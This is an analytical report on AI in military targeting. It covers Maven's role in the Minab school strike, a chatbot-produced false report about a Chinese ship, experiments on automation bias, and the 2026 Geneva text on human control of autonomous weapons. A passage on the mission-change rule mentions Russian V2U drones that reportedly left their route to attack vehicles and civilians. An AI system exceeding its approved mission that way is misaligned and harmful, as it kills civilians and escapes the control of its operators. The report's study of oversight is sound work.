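Bloomberg gives the most detailed account of the cause, based on sources who took part in the military's internal review. They said that military records still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then included it in its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, citing the same investigation, adds that satellite images had not been updated in time. Chennamkulath also writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) that the intelligence record was not updated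 after the site changed.

An earlier Bloomberg story may explain why. *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026) is a forum post that reproduces a summary of the story by the Russian broadcaster RT. According to this summary, an American analyst noticed in 2019 that the supposed naval facility was an elementary school, but recorded this in a program not connected to the official target database, so commanders never saw it. This is a third-hand version of what unnamed people told Bloomberg, so it deserves some caution, but it fits the later findings.

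If Bloomberg's sources are right, AI played a part in the strike, but the error was in the database before the software made its recommendation. A planner who drew up the list by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because military databases still showed the embassy at its old address.

Maven may still have made the strike more likely. Bloomberg reported that it cut the time needed to prepare a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Working more slowly, planners might have chosen fewer sites for the first day and left out the school. A planner who spent an hour on the school's entry might also have checked a recent satellite image. Neither is certain, because planners in a hurry have always copied from old lists.

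A recommendation from Maven could also look like new evidence when it only repeated an old record. Suppose the database labels a building a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommends attacking it because of that label. An analyst who sees both might count them as two separate reasons to think the building is military, even though both come from the same record.

Lack of time is a weak excuse for not checking a building that had been on file for years. If it takes ten minutes to check a recent picture of a site for signs of civilian use, such as a playground, checking all 1,000 of the first day's targets would take 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for twenty people. Some sites would need much longer, and a picture doesn't always show what happens inside a building. But even at an hour per site, the same twenty people would need only about four 12-hour shifts.

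The military had specialists whose job was to look for this sort of danger to civilians, but Bloomberg reported that they did not assess the school before the strike. It linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Officials made those decisions, and using slower targeting software would not have changed them.

Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, according to Keating. Central Command tightened its procedures and now makes more use of AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reports. These changes could help, because a program can compare each record's date with that of the latest picture and flag entries that nobody has checked for years, a dull job that people do badly. But a second program that reads the same wrong record will probably repeat the first one's mistake, just as a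 second Patriot operator gains little by looking at the same false symbol. The check needs new information, such as a fresh picture or the note an analyst left in another database.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, the US military received a false intelligence report, produced with the help of AI, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in a CNN story on 18 September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

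The incident began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other transmissions, and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report.

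The report circulated within the military, and commanders started preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then re-examined the intelligence behind the report, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

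One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". The second claim is hard to assess, because nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command for the Pacific answered its questions. The account therefore depends on four unnamed people, though it is quite specific about the mistake. Keating points out that CNN didn't explain exactly how the analyst got the chatbot to reach its conclusion or how officials discovered the error.

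The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An officer who receives a chatbot's answer in a chat window can see where it came from and may well doubt it. The same answer formatted as an intelligence report looks as though an analyst has read and weighed the sources. Each officer who passes it on can then make it look better supported, even though they are all relying on the same answer.

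Analysts made this kind of mistake long before chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data behind it.

The officials stopped the boarding because they examined the intelligence itself, which shows that human review can work even at a late stage. If they had accepted the report that the ship was carrying nuclear components and asked only whether the proposed response suited such a ship, they would probably have let the operation go ahead.

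They also had advantages that nobody reviewing the school seems to have had. A Chinese ship carrying parts for a nuclear weapon is an extraordinary claim, and boarding it would have had obvious diplomatic consequences, so somebody was likely to ask for the evidence. A Revolutionary Guard facility would not stand out on a list of 1,000 Iranian targets. Boarding a ship also takes hours to prepare, and a crew can turn back. Reviewers who mainly look for anything odd will miss errors that look normal, as most errors in a target database probably do.

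We can't conclude that such reports usually get caught, because nobody could have described the errors that went unnoticed. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and warned that the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. Different commands use different AI systems, with different safety procedures.

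### What the Pentagon's answer leaves open

Congress held a hearing on AI in targeting on 16 September, two days before CNN published its story. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

The Pentagon answers this kind of criticism by saying that people make the decisions. According to Schuler's summary, its AI principles make personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgment over the systems they use, and require those systems to be traceable, reliable and governable. In October, David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, made the same argument about Minab, saying that AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final call. This was his personal assessment and isn't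 evidence from the inquiry.

The claim that people made the decision is probably still correct. Bloomberg described Maven as informing people's decisions and did not report that software ordered or carried out the strike. But the witnesses' warning could be correct too. The people who approved the strike apparently meant to destroy a Revolutionary Guard facility. If so, nobody decided to attack a school, and the missiles hit the chosen site when the facility was no longer there.

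The published accounts of Minab lack the information outsiders would need to judge how much control people had. They omit what the approving officer saw on the screen, how long the officer looked at it, whether the officer could see the age of the record, and how many of Maven's recommendations officers rejected. They also don't establish whether Claude had anything to do with the school's entry, or whether an older part of Maven copied it from the database.

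Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, had tracked about 300 incidents of civilian harm in Iran by June, according to RT's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, but found it difficult to tell whether the United States or Israel was responsible. Dividing 300 by 13,000 would not give an error rate for Maven, because some of those incidents must have resulted from Israeli strikes, and others probably from attacks on real military targets that also hit people nearby.

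The Pentagon's inquiry could answer several of these questions. It began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). According to RT's summary, they finished in April. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 13 October Representative Jason Crow wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking him to say by 26 October when the findings would be published. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections in November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a date.

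## Experiments on whether people overrule a machine's advice

The Pentagon hasn't said how many of Maven's recommendations its officers rejected, and a rejection rate alone wouldn't show whether they rejected the ones that were wrong. Experiments can show this because the researchers write the advice and know which of it is wrong. They can count how often people accept a machine's wrong advice, which is automation bias, and how often people reject its correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

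### Nine thousand adults identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Participants learned which features to look for, such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five pictures. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, an adviser gave a second opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

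People who were least familiar with AI changed their answers after its advice 19% of the time, compared with 29% for people with moderate familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Someone who has read about AI in the news may be impressed by it without knowing how it fails.

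Changing an answer to follow advice can correct an error or introduce one. Among participants who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background were corrections, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. So knowledge of AI may help people choose which advice to take, as well as making them more cautious.

But the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, and guessing would give 2.5. Most participants therefore had little basis for overruling anyone's advice. The results are better evidence of whom people believe when they are unsure than of how a trained observer treats a machine's mistake.

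### Cadets and serving personnel

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

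The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected it in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%.

Those two figures probably exaggerate people's distrust. The cadets did 1,180 of the easier rounds, and an AI advised them in about 44% of rounds, so they received advice in roughly 520 of the easier ones. The published percentages are based on 516 rounds, which therefore seem to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer may have been counted as rejecting good advice.

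If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, and the cadets' first answers were as accurate as during practice (77%), they would have started with a wrong answer in about 60 of the 258 rounds where the AI was right. They corrected about 29 of these, so they would have rejected right advice roughly half the times they needed it. That share would be higher if the time limit made their first answers less accurate.

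Rejecting a machine's correct advice can be deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The experiment in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to real targeting. Researchers built a close replica of a targeting program and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers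 than from the program. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, says they found no automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is hard to reconcile with the Israeli officers who described approving names in about twenty seconds each. One explanation is that participants in an experiment have no commander waiting for more targets. The study also measured how willing people were to approve strikes, and people can approve fewer strikes without getting better at picking out the bad ones.

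Australian researchers found a third pattern, in which people took little notice of the machine. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment in which 81 officer cadets played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers, and either clicked to shoot or held fire. Some clips carried labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference.

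In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues report that cadets chose correctly in 77.6% of the clear clips and 69.4% of the blurred ones. Many of the mistakes involved an oddly shaped camera. The researchers' statistical model gives a 94% chance of a correct decision in the clear clips when a person in military clothing holds a rifle, but 32% when the same person holds the camera, which means cadets usually shot the person with the camera. Replacing a wrong label with a right one had no estimated effect in those clips.

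Still, the study had only 81 participants, so it can't rule out effects large enough to matter. In one set of blurred clips, the model's estimate was 87% with wrong labels and 70% with no labels, and even that gap could have been due to chance.

### A robot that disagreed at random

People deferred far more in the experiment reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The 135 participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a humanoid robot gave its opinion, and they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with their first answer half the time, at random.

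When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. Accuracy would have fallen to about 46% if they had reversed 58% of their answers regardless of whether they were right, so they were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones. Those who kept their first answer had also been more confident in it. The researchers didn't intend the task to resemble real targeting, and an important difference is that participants had only a fading memory to check the robot's opinion against.

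People also have little to check advice against when they must decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. After reading this recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser changed their choice.

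The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their minds again. Some might have done so without any advice, since no comparison group answered the question more than once without it. But the robot and human advisers had almost the same effect, so the cadets' readiness to be persuaded may be a bigger problem than any special trust in machines.

### What a reviewer's rejections achieve

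Both kinds of error affect how many wrong targets get through a review. Suppose a share *e* of a program's proposals is wrong. Reviewers catch a share *d* of the wrong ones, but also reject a share *f* of the correct ones. The share of approved targets that is wrong is then

*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

The fraction divides the wrong proposals that reviewers approve by all the proposals they approve. The table applies this to hypothetical reviewers judging 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong (*e* = 0.10).

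| Reviewer | Wrong ones caught (*d*) | Correct ones rejected (*f*) | Wrong approved | Correct approved | Share of approvals that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 5% | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Hurried | 10% | 1% | 90 | 891 | 9.2% |
| Rejects a fifth at random | 20% | 20% | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| Very suspicious | 90% | 45% | 10 | 495 | 2.0% |

The hurried reviewer barely lowers the share of approved targets that are wrong, from 10% with no review to 9.2%. Even the careful reviewer lets half of the mistakes through.

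The random reviewer's approved list contains the same share of mistakes as the original, even though turning down 200 proposals might look independent-minded. This makes the Israeli result difficult to interpret. If the personnel rejected the program's good and bad proposals equally often, their distrust would reduce the number of strikes without making each strike more likely to be right.

The very suspicious reviewer approves the fewest wrong targets but rejects 405 correct ones. Some of those might be missile launchers that are later used to kill people.

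Improving the proposals can reduce errors more than improving the review. If only 2% of proposals were wrong, the hurried reviewer's list would be 1.8% wrong, about a third of the careful reviewer's 5.5%. Better software may make reviewers less alert, though. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. But even a reviewer who caught nothing would pass a list that was only 2% wrong, so fewer mistakes can get through while people get worse at catching them.

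### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Deciding before seeing a machine's advice isn't enough to stop people from being swayed by it. Participants decided first in the aircraft experiments and with Holbrook's robot, and many still changed their answers after seeing the advice. These experiments don't show how much deciding first helps, because none had a comparison group that saw the advice first.

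Telling people how reliable the adviser is seems more promising. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still being tested, while matched members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response was sensible, but it only helps if the descriptions are accurate. In this experiment they were misleading, because the researchers made both advisers wrong equally often.

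A general warning that the machine makes mistakes has had mixed results. The Australian cadets received one, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first error, even though later labels could be right. Holbrook's robot also told participants that it was fallible, but they usually deferred to it. The cadets could look at the video themselves, which may explain the difference.

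Extra time probably helps people judge a machine's advice only if they also have something to check it against. Holbrook's participants could look at the picture for as long as they liked when it returned, but the symbol was gone. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time.

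Explanations of a machine's advice can help or harm people's decisions. Shereshevsky reports that giving the Israeli personnel more detailed information removed the gap between the program and the human officers. That is an improvement if the detail helped people recognize sound proposals, but not if it only made the program more persuasive. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that made users think critically and verify the output independently worked best.

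Training is the remedy armies like most, and West Point does teach its cadets about AI. But the cadets were also better than the public at identifying aircraft, getting 77% right in practice compared with 52%, and they took part three years later. They were still better at resisting wrong advice after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. However, AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice after adjusting for the other differences. Something about the cadets seems to have protected them, but it may not have been their knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove training was the cause.

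People who practise with a flawed program could learn to make its errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had sorted images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took the AI away. An army that wants officers to check a program's work may therefore need to have them practise without it first.

### Volunteers at a screen and soldiers under fire

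Participants with nothing at stake may accept advice because checking it is tedious. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it gave experts tasks that fitted their own work. Five of the nine that did recruited people from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who earn more by working faster. On this evidence, experiments on the public overstate how readily an analyst would accept a bad target.

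Other features of the experiments may make people look more independent than they would be in war. The aircraft adviser and Holbrook's robot were no better than chance, while a program in service is right most of the time, so its users have more reason to trust it. The Australian cadets weren't tired and watched clips of 20 seconds, which some complained felt slow, whereas Patriot crews had to stay alert through hours in which nothing happened.

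We can also learn little about experienced commanders from these participants, because the cadets were mostly in their late teens or early twenties. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but asked what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. Their answers don't show whether they would overrule it.

None of these experiments tested advice from a chatbot that an officer can question. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) warned in March that the Pentagon was rushing to deploy tools based on language models, although research suggests such tools can undermine human thought. A fluent written argument might be more persuasive than a label on an aircraft, or it might give people more statements to check.

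The biggest difference from the experiments may be that soldiers work under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the people who wrote the procedures, not from automation bias in the operator. The Israeli officers who said their army let them adopt Lavender's lists without checking the intelligence were describing such a procedure. An officer who would have doubted the program in an experiment might still have approved its list.

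## What meaningful human control would require: the text agreed in Geneva in 2026

Experiments can measure how often people check a machine's advice, but not how much checking the law should require. Governments have discussed that question at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. On 4 September 2026, a group of experts representing 128 countries agreed on a text about it.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The September text lists what a future agreement could contain, but is not itself a treaty.

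### How the word "meaningful" dropped out

Richard Moyes and the British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. (The group is named after the article of the 1977 protocol that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful.) The word "meaningful" was supposed to prevent an army from satisfying a demand for human control just by having somebody press a button.

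Diplomats held three yearly meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Many of them liked the phrase "meaningful human control", but it gave armies no practical guidance. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper published by the US Air Force's Air University, Cook calls the standard "useless, and potentially harmful" unless somebody refines it. Cook proposes judging a weapon on time, geography and "discernment", which presumably means how well the weapon tells targets apart.

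Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) thought that attempts to define "meaningful human control" tended to be too loose or too strict. They believed a Dutch proposal would let a weapon operate without human control after launch, which is most dangerous where civilians live. But they doubted that one strict rule could suit every weapon. A system that shoots down incoming rockets may need much less supervision than one that looks for targets in a town.

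Several governments disliked the phrase. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected that "human control" was a new term, that the law of armed conflict doesn't require it, and that states understood it differently. It wanted the group to spell out existing legal duties and specific ways of meeting them. The United States had already argued for "appropriate" levels of human judgment in its 2018 paper, *Human Machine Interaction in the Development Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, partly because computers may do some jobs better than people.

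Israel worried that readers would take "human judgment and control" to mean that somebody must supervise the weapon the whole time. Its delegate argued that people can also exercise judgment when they design a weapon, plan a mission or switch the weapon on, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout an operation, because air defence leaves too little time for that.

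By December 2025 the working draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which lets the amount of control vary with the situation. In September 2026 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed changing this to "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer describes "control". Britain welcomed the change, arguing that control by people is only part of what keeps a weapon within the law. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both words. Greece also preferred the old order, but accepted the new one because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

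In den Bosch used the new order when presenting the adopted report. Campaigners had noticed the trend. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists a discussion held during the September session whose title includes "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty, but some of the sceptics could probably accept its position on control. Its delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. By this standard, a gunner controls an artillery shell by knowing roughly where it will land and how far the blast will reach.

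### Which weapons the text covers

The adopted report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system" (paragraph 25, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

The most important word in the paragraph is "capable". Before the group adopted the text, In den Bosch put on record that it doesn't matter what a weapon was designed for or what it mainly does. A United Nations transcript shows that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on either criterion.

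The Geneva definition differs from the Pentagon's approach, which depends partly on the rules a weapon's users follow. It seems to cover a Patriot battery even in semi-automatic mode, because the crew could switch it to automatic. It may also cover a Ukrainian drone that can load a mission to hunt for targets, even if its pilot always picks the target by hand. A drone that can only follow an object its pilot has locked on to would fall outside the definition, because it doesn't select targets. So would the SMASH rifle sight when a soldier chooses each target.

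Falling under the definition doesn't make a weapon illegal. It means that the safeguards in the rest of the text apply.

Choosing a "specific group of targets" before launch can apparently take a weapon out of the definition. In den Bosch explained that this means a group the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a type of target and the weapon determines which objects belong to it, the definition still applies. The distinction resembles the one in the Pentagon's directive, and the same cases are hard to place, such as the scattered tank formation and the propane tanks at a single gas station.

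Human Rights Watch has warned that the word "identifying" might narrow the definition, since a weapon has to identify, select and engage a target to qualify. A manufacturer might argue, for example, that its weapon only reacts to a heat signal and doesn't identify anything.

### Software that proposes targets to a person

Israel's Lavender program probably falls outside the definition, because people had to approve each name and then carry out the attack. The definition depends on whether a system can attack without human intervention. It sets no minimum standard for the quality of that intervention, so an officer who approves a name in twenty seconds still counts as intervening.

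The American military's Maven system would fall outside it for the same reason. So the text's safeguards on understanding and supervision may not apply to the software that has influenced the most strikes. The ordinary law of armed conflict, including the duty to verify targets, still applies, but it already applied before the experts met.

The definition could cover some of this software through the words "operating together". Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. In den Bosch said the new wording means the same, but a post on EJIL: Talk! questions this. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The station would not be functionally integrated with the battery, but the two could be said to operate together.

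Suppose a network finds a target with a drone, identifies it with a program in a headquarters and sends the location to a launcher, which fires only after an officer presses "Approve". If somebody could remove that step by changing a setting, the whole network, including the program that identifies the target, is arguably capable of attacking without human intervention. If a crew has to load and aim the launcher by hand before it can fire, the network can't attack without human intervention.

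EJIL: Talk! points out that sensors and programs that aren't themselves weapons might need a legal review as parts of a weapon, merely because they could contribute to an autonomous attack. Governments may not have intended this odd consequence, but it would at least make somebody examine targeting software before officers started to rely on it.

### What the text forbids

*Rolling text* (2025), that year's last draft from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), forbids the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or can't be used lawfully for some other reason. It also forbids attacks on civilians and any use in which the attackers can't anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires.

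Human Rights Watch complained that these rules largely repeat existing law, which seems right. Existing law already forbids an army to attack civilians with any weapon, so a rule against doing it with an autonomous one adds little. The rule about effects is more useful because it gives lawyers something specific to look for. An army that had tested a drone only over open fields would struggle to show that it could anticipate what the drone would do in a town.

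Campaigners want two further prohibitions. One would cover weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. Under the draft, states should ensure such control, but its absence is not grounds for a ban. The other would cover autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch argues for this ban on the grounds of human dignity and the risk of biased software. There is also a practical reason for it, since a soldier may surrender after the weapon is on its way, whereas a parked tank is still a military object.

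The December draft would also have had states refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. On 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch removed this paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, but a softer "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Armenia said it would have liked the revised text to deal with transfers and the risk of weapons ending up in other hands.

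### Seven questions to ask of a weapon

The rest of the December draft covers what an army has to do before and during an attack. Each requirement can be rephrased as a question about a real weapon.

| Requirement in the December 2025 draft | Question |
|---|---|
| Users can anticipate and control the effects | Before launch, can they tell what the weapon might hit? |
| Limits on types of target | What can it attack, and do civilians own such things? |
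| Limits on time, area and number of attacks | How long can it search, where, and how often can it strike? |
| A person assesses the legal duties within a responsible chain of command | Who judged this attack lawful, and who answers for it? |
| The weapon can't significantly change its mission without a person | Can it choose a new kind of target or leave its area? |
| Testing and training make its abilities and limits understood | Do its operators know when it tends to fail? |
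| Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both | Who can stop it, and until what moment? |

The December draft restricts autonomous weapons to "military objects", but some objects are military only because of how somebody uses them. A school can become a military objective when soldiers move in and stop being one when they leave, and a weapon searching for that type of building wouldn't detect the change. The ICRC wanted the September text to allow only objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks. Propane tanks at a gas station aren't military by nature, so the ICRC's rule would have forbidden an autonomous weapon from seeking them out.

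Neither the draft nor the ICRC's proposals set a maximum time or area. The two limits depend on each other, because people move in and out of an area. A car at 50 kilometres an hour crosses a zone one kilometre wide in 72 seconds. A commander with a perfect view of that zone at launch would know little about who was in it half an hour later. A weapon that circles for hours therefore needs either a nearly empty area or a type of target that civilians don't have, such as a military radar.

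The number of attacks matters because software can repeat an error. If a program mistakes a certain farm vehicle for a rocket launcher, a weapon limited to one attack can destroy one such vehicle, while a group of drones allowed twenty attacks might destroy twenty before anybody notices. In den Bosch's proposals in September left out the limit on the number of attacks, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt were among those who asked for it back.

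The rule about changing a mission is partly aimed at software that keeps learning during an operation. Türkiye accepted it on the understanding that a weapon may still navigate and protect itself within limits a person has already approved. The seven Russian V2U drones that reportedly left their route to attack vehicles and civilians would have broken the rule if no operator redirected them.

The requirement to be able to stop a weapon is weaker than it appears, because a weapon can meet the December wording with a self-destruct mechanism instead of a radio link. A drone with no radio and a ten-minute timer might pass, although at 90 kilometres an hour it could fly 15 kilometres and nobody could call it off. The timer limits how long the danger lasts, but it doesn't protect civilians who arrive before it runs out.

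A weapon can also do well on most of these questions and still kill the wrong person. The Patriot batteries that shot down Lieutenant White in 2003 had a restricted type of target, a limited area to defend, a chain of command and a way to abort an interceptor. These safeguards did not prevent his death when, by Hawley's account, the director gave an order without realizing what it would trigger.

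It therefore matters whether an army must meet all the requirements or can choose among them. The ICRC said every measure is necessary, although the details will vary. Canada replied that it didn't regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" could turn essential safeguards into options. On Canada's reading, an army might cite the tiny area a drone searches to defend using it even though nobody can stop it, but on the ICRC's reading the small area wouldn't be enough.

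### "Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable"

An earlier draft called on states to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. The December 2025 draft dropped this wording and required only that those people can adequately anticipate and control the effects. Human Rights Watch objected that the four qualities are essential to meaningful human control and asked the chair to restore the passage.

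The December wording may keep most of what "predictable" and "reliable" meant, because users can't anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves erratically. Losing the other two words would matter more. A weapon is traceable if investigators can work out afterwards what it did and who set it up to do so. The unencrypted computer in the gas-station drone made this fairly easy, but outsiders still can't trace how the school in Minab passed through Maven.

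"Explainable" is the hardest of the four to achieve. Engineers often can't give a simple reason why image-recognition software took one shape for a tank and another for a bus. A strict rule requiring explanations might exclude software that makes fewer mistakes than a simpler program that people understand. An army could instead test the software on thousands of pictures and teach operators when it fails, but it still might not be able to explain any single decision. The testing and training would help a commander decide whether to launch the weapon, but would be less useful to an investigator who needs to know why the weapon hit a particular bus.

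The four words had returned by 1 September 2026, when Human Rights Watch listed them among the parts of the draft worth keeping. Two days later In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations thought one paragraph used terms with no agreed legal meaning, probably including these four words, and he added explanations of the terms. He also changed a requirement that people understand the weapon to one that it "can be understood", because it is difficult to ensure that people understand it. An army might meet the new requirement by providing a good manual, even if nobody has read it.

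The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week after the text was adopted. There, In den Bosch described the text in similar terms, saying that it must be possible to understand the use and expected effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the final text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

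### What governments decided in November

The experts' report left the next step to a review conference of the convention's members. Pressure for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross jointly appealed for binding rules, warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

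The conference ended on 21 November with governments giving the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Governments will decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished, according to the legal news site Jurist.

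The United States preferred voluntary norms to new prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate had said there was no convincing case for further restrictions and that autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons. Russia also called human control important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, which would let an army count almost any procedure as control.

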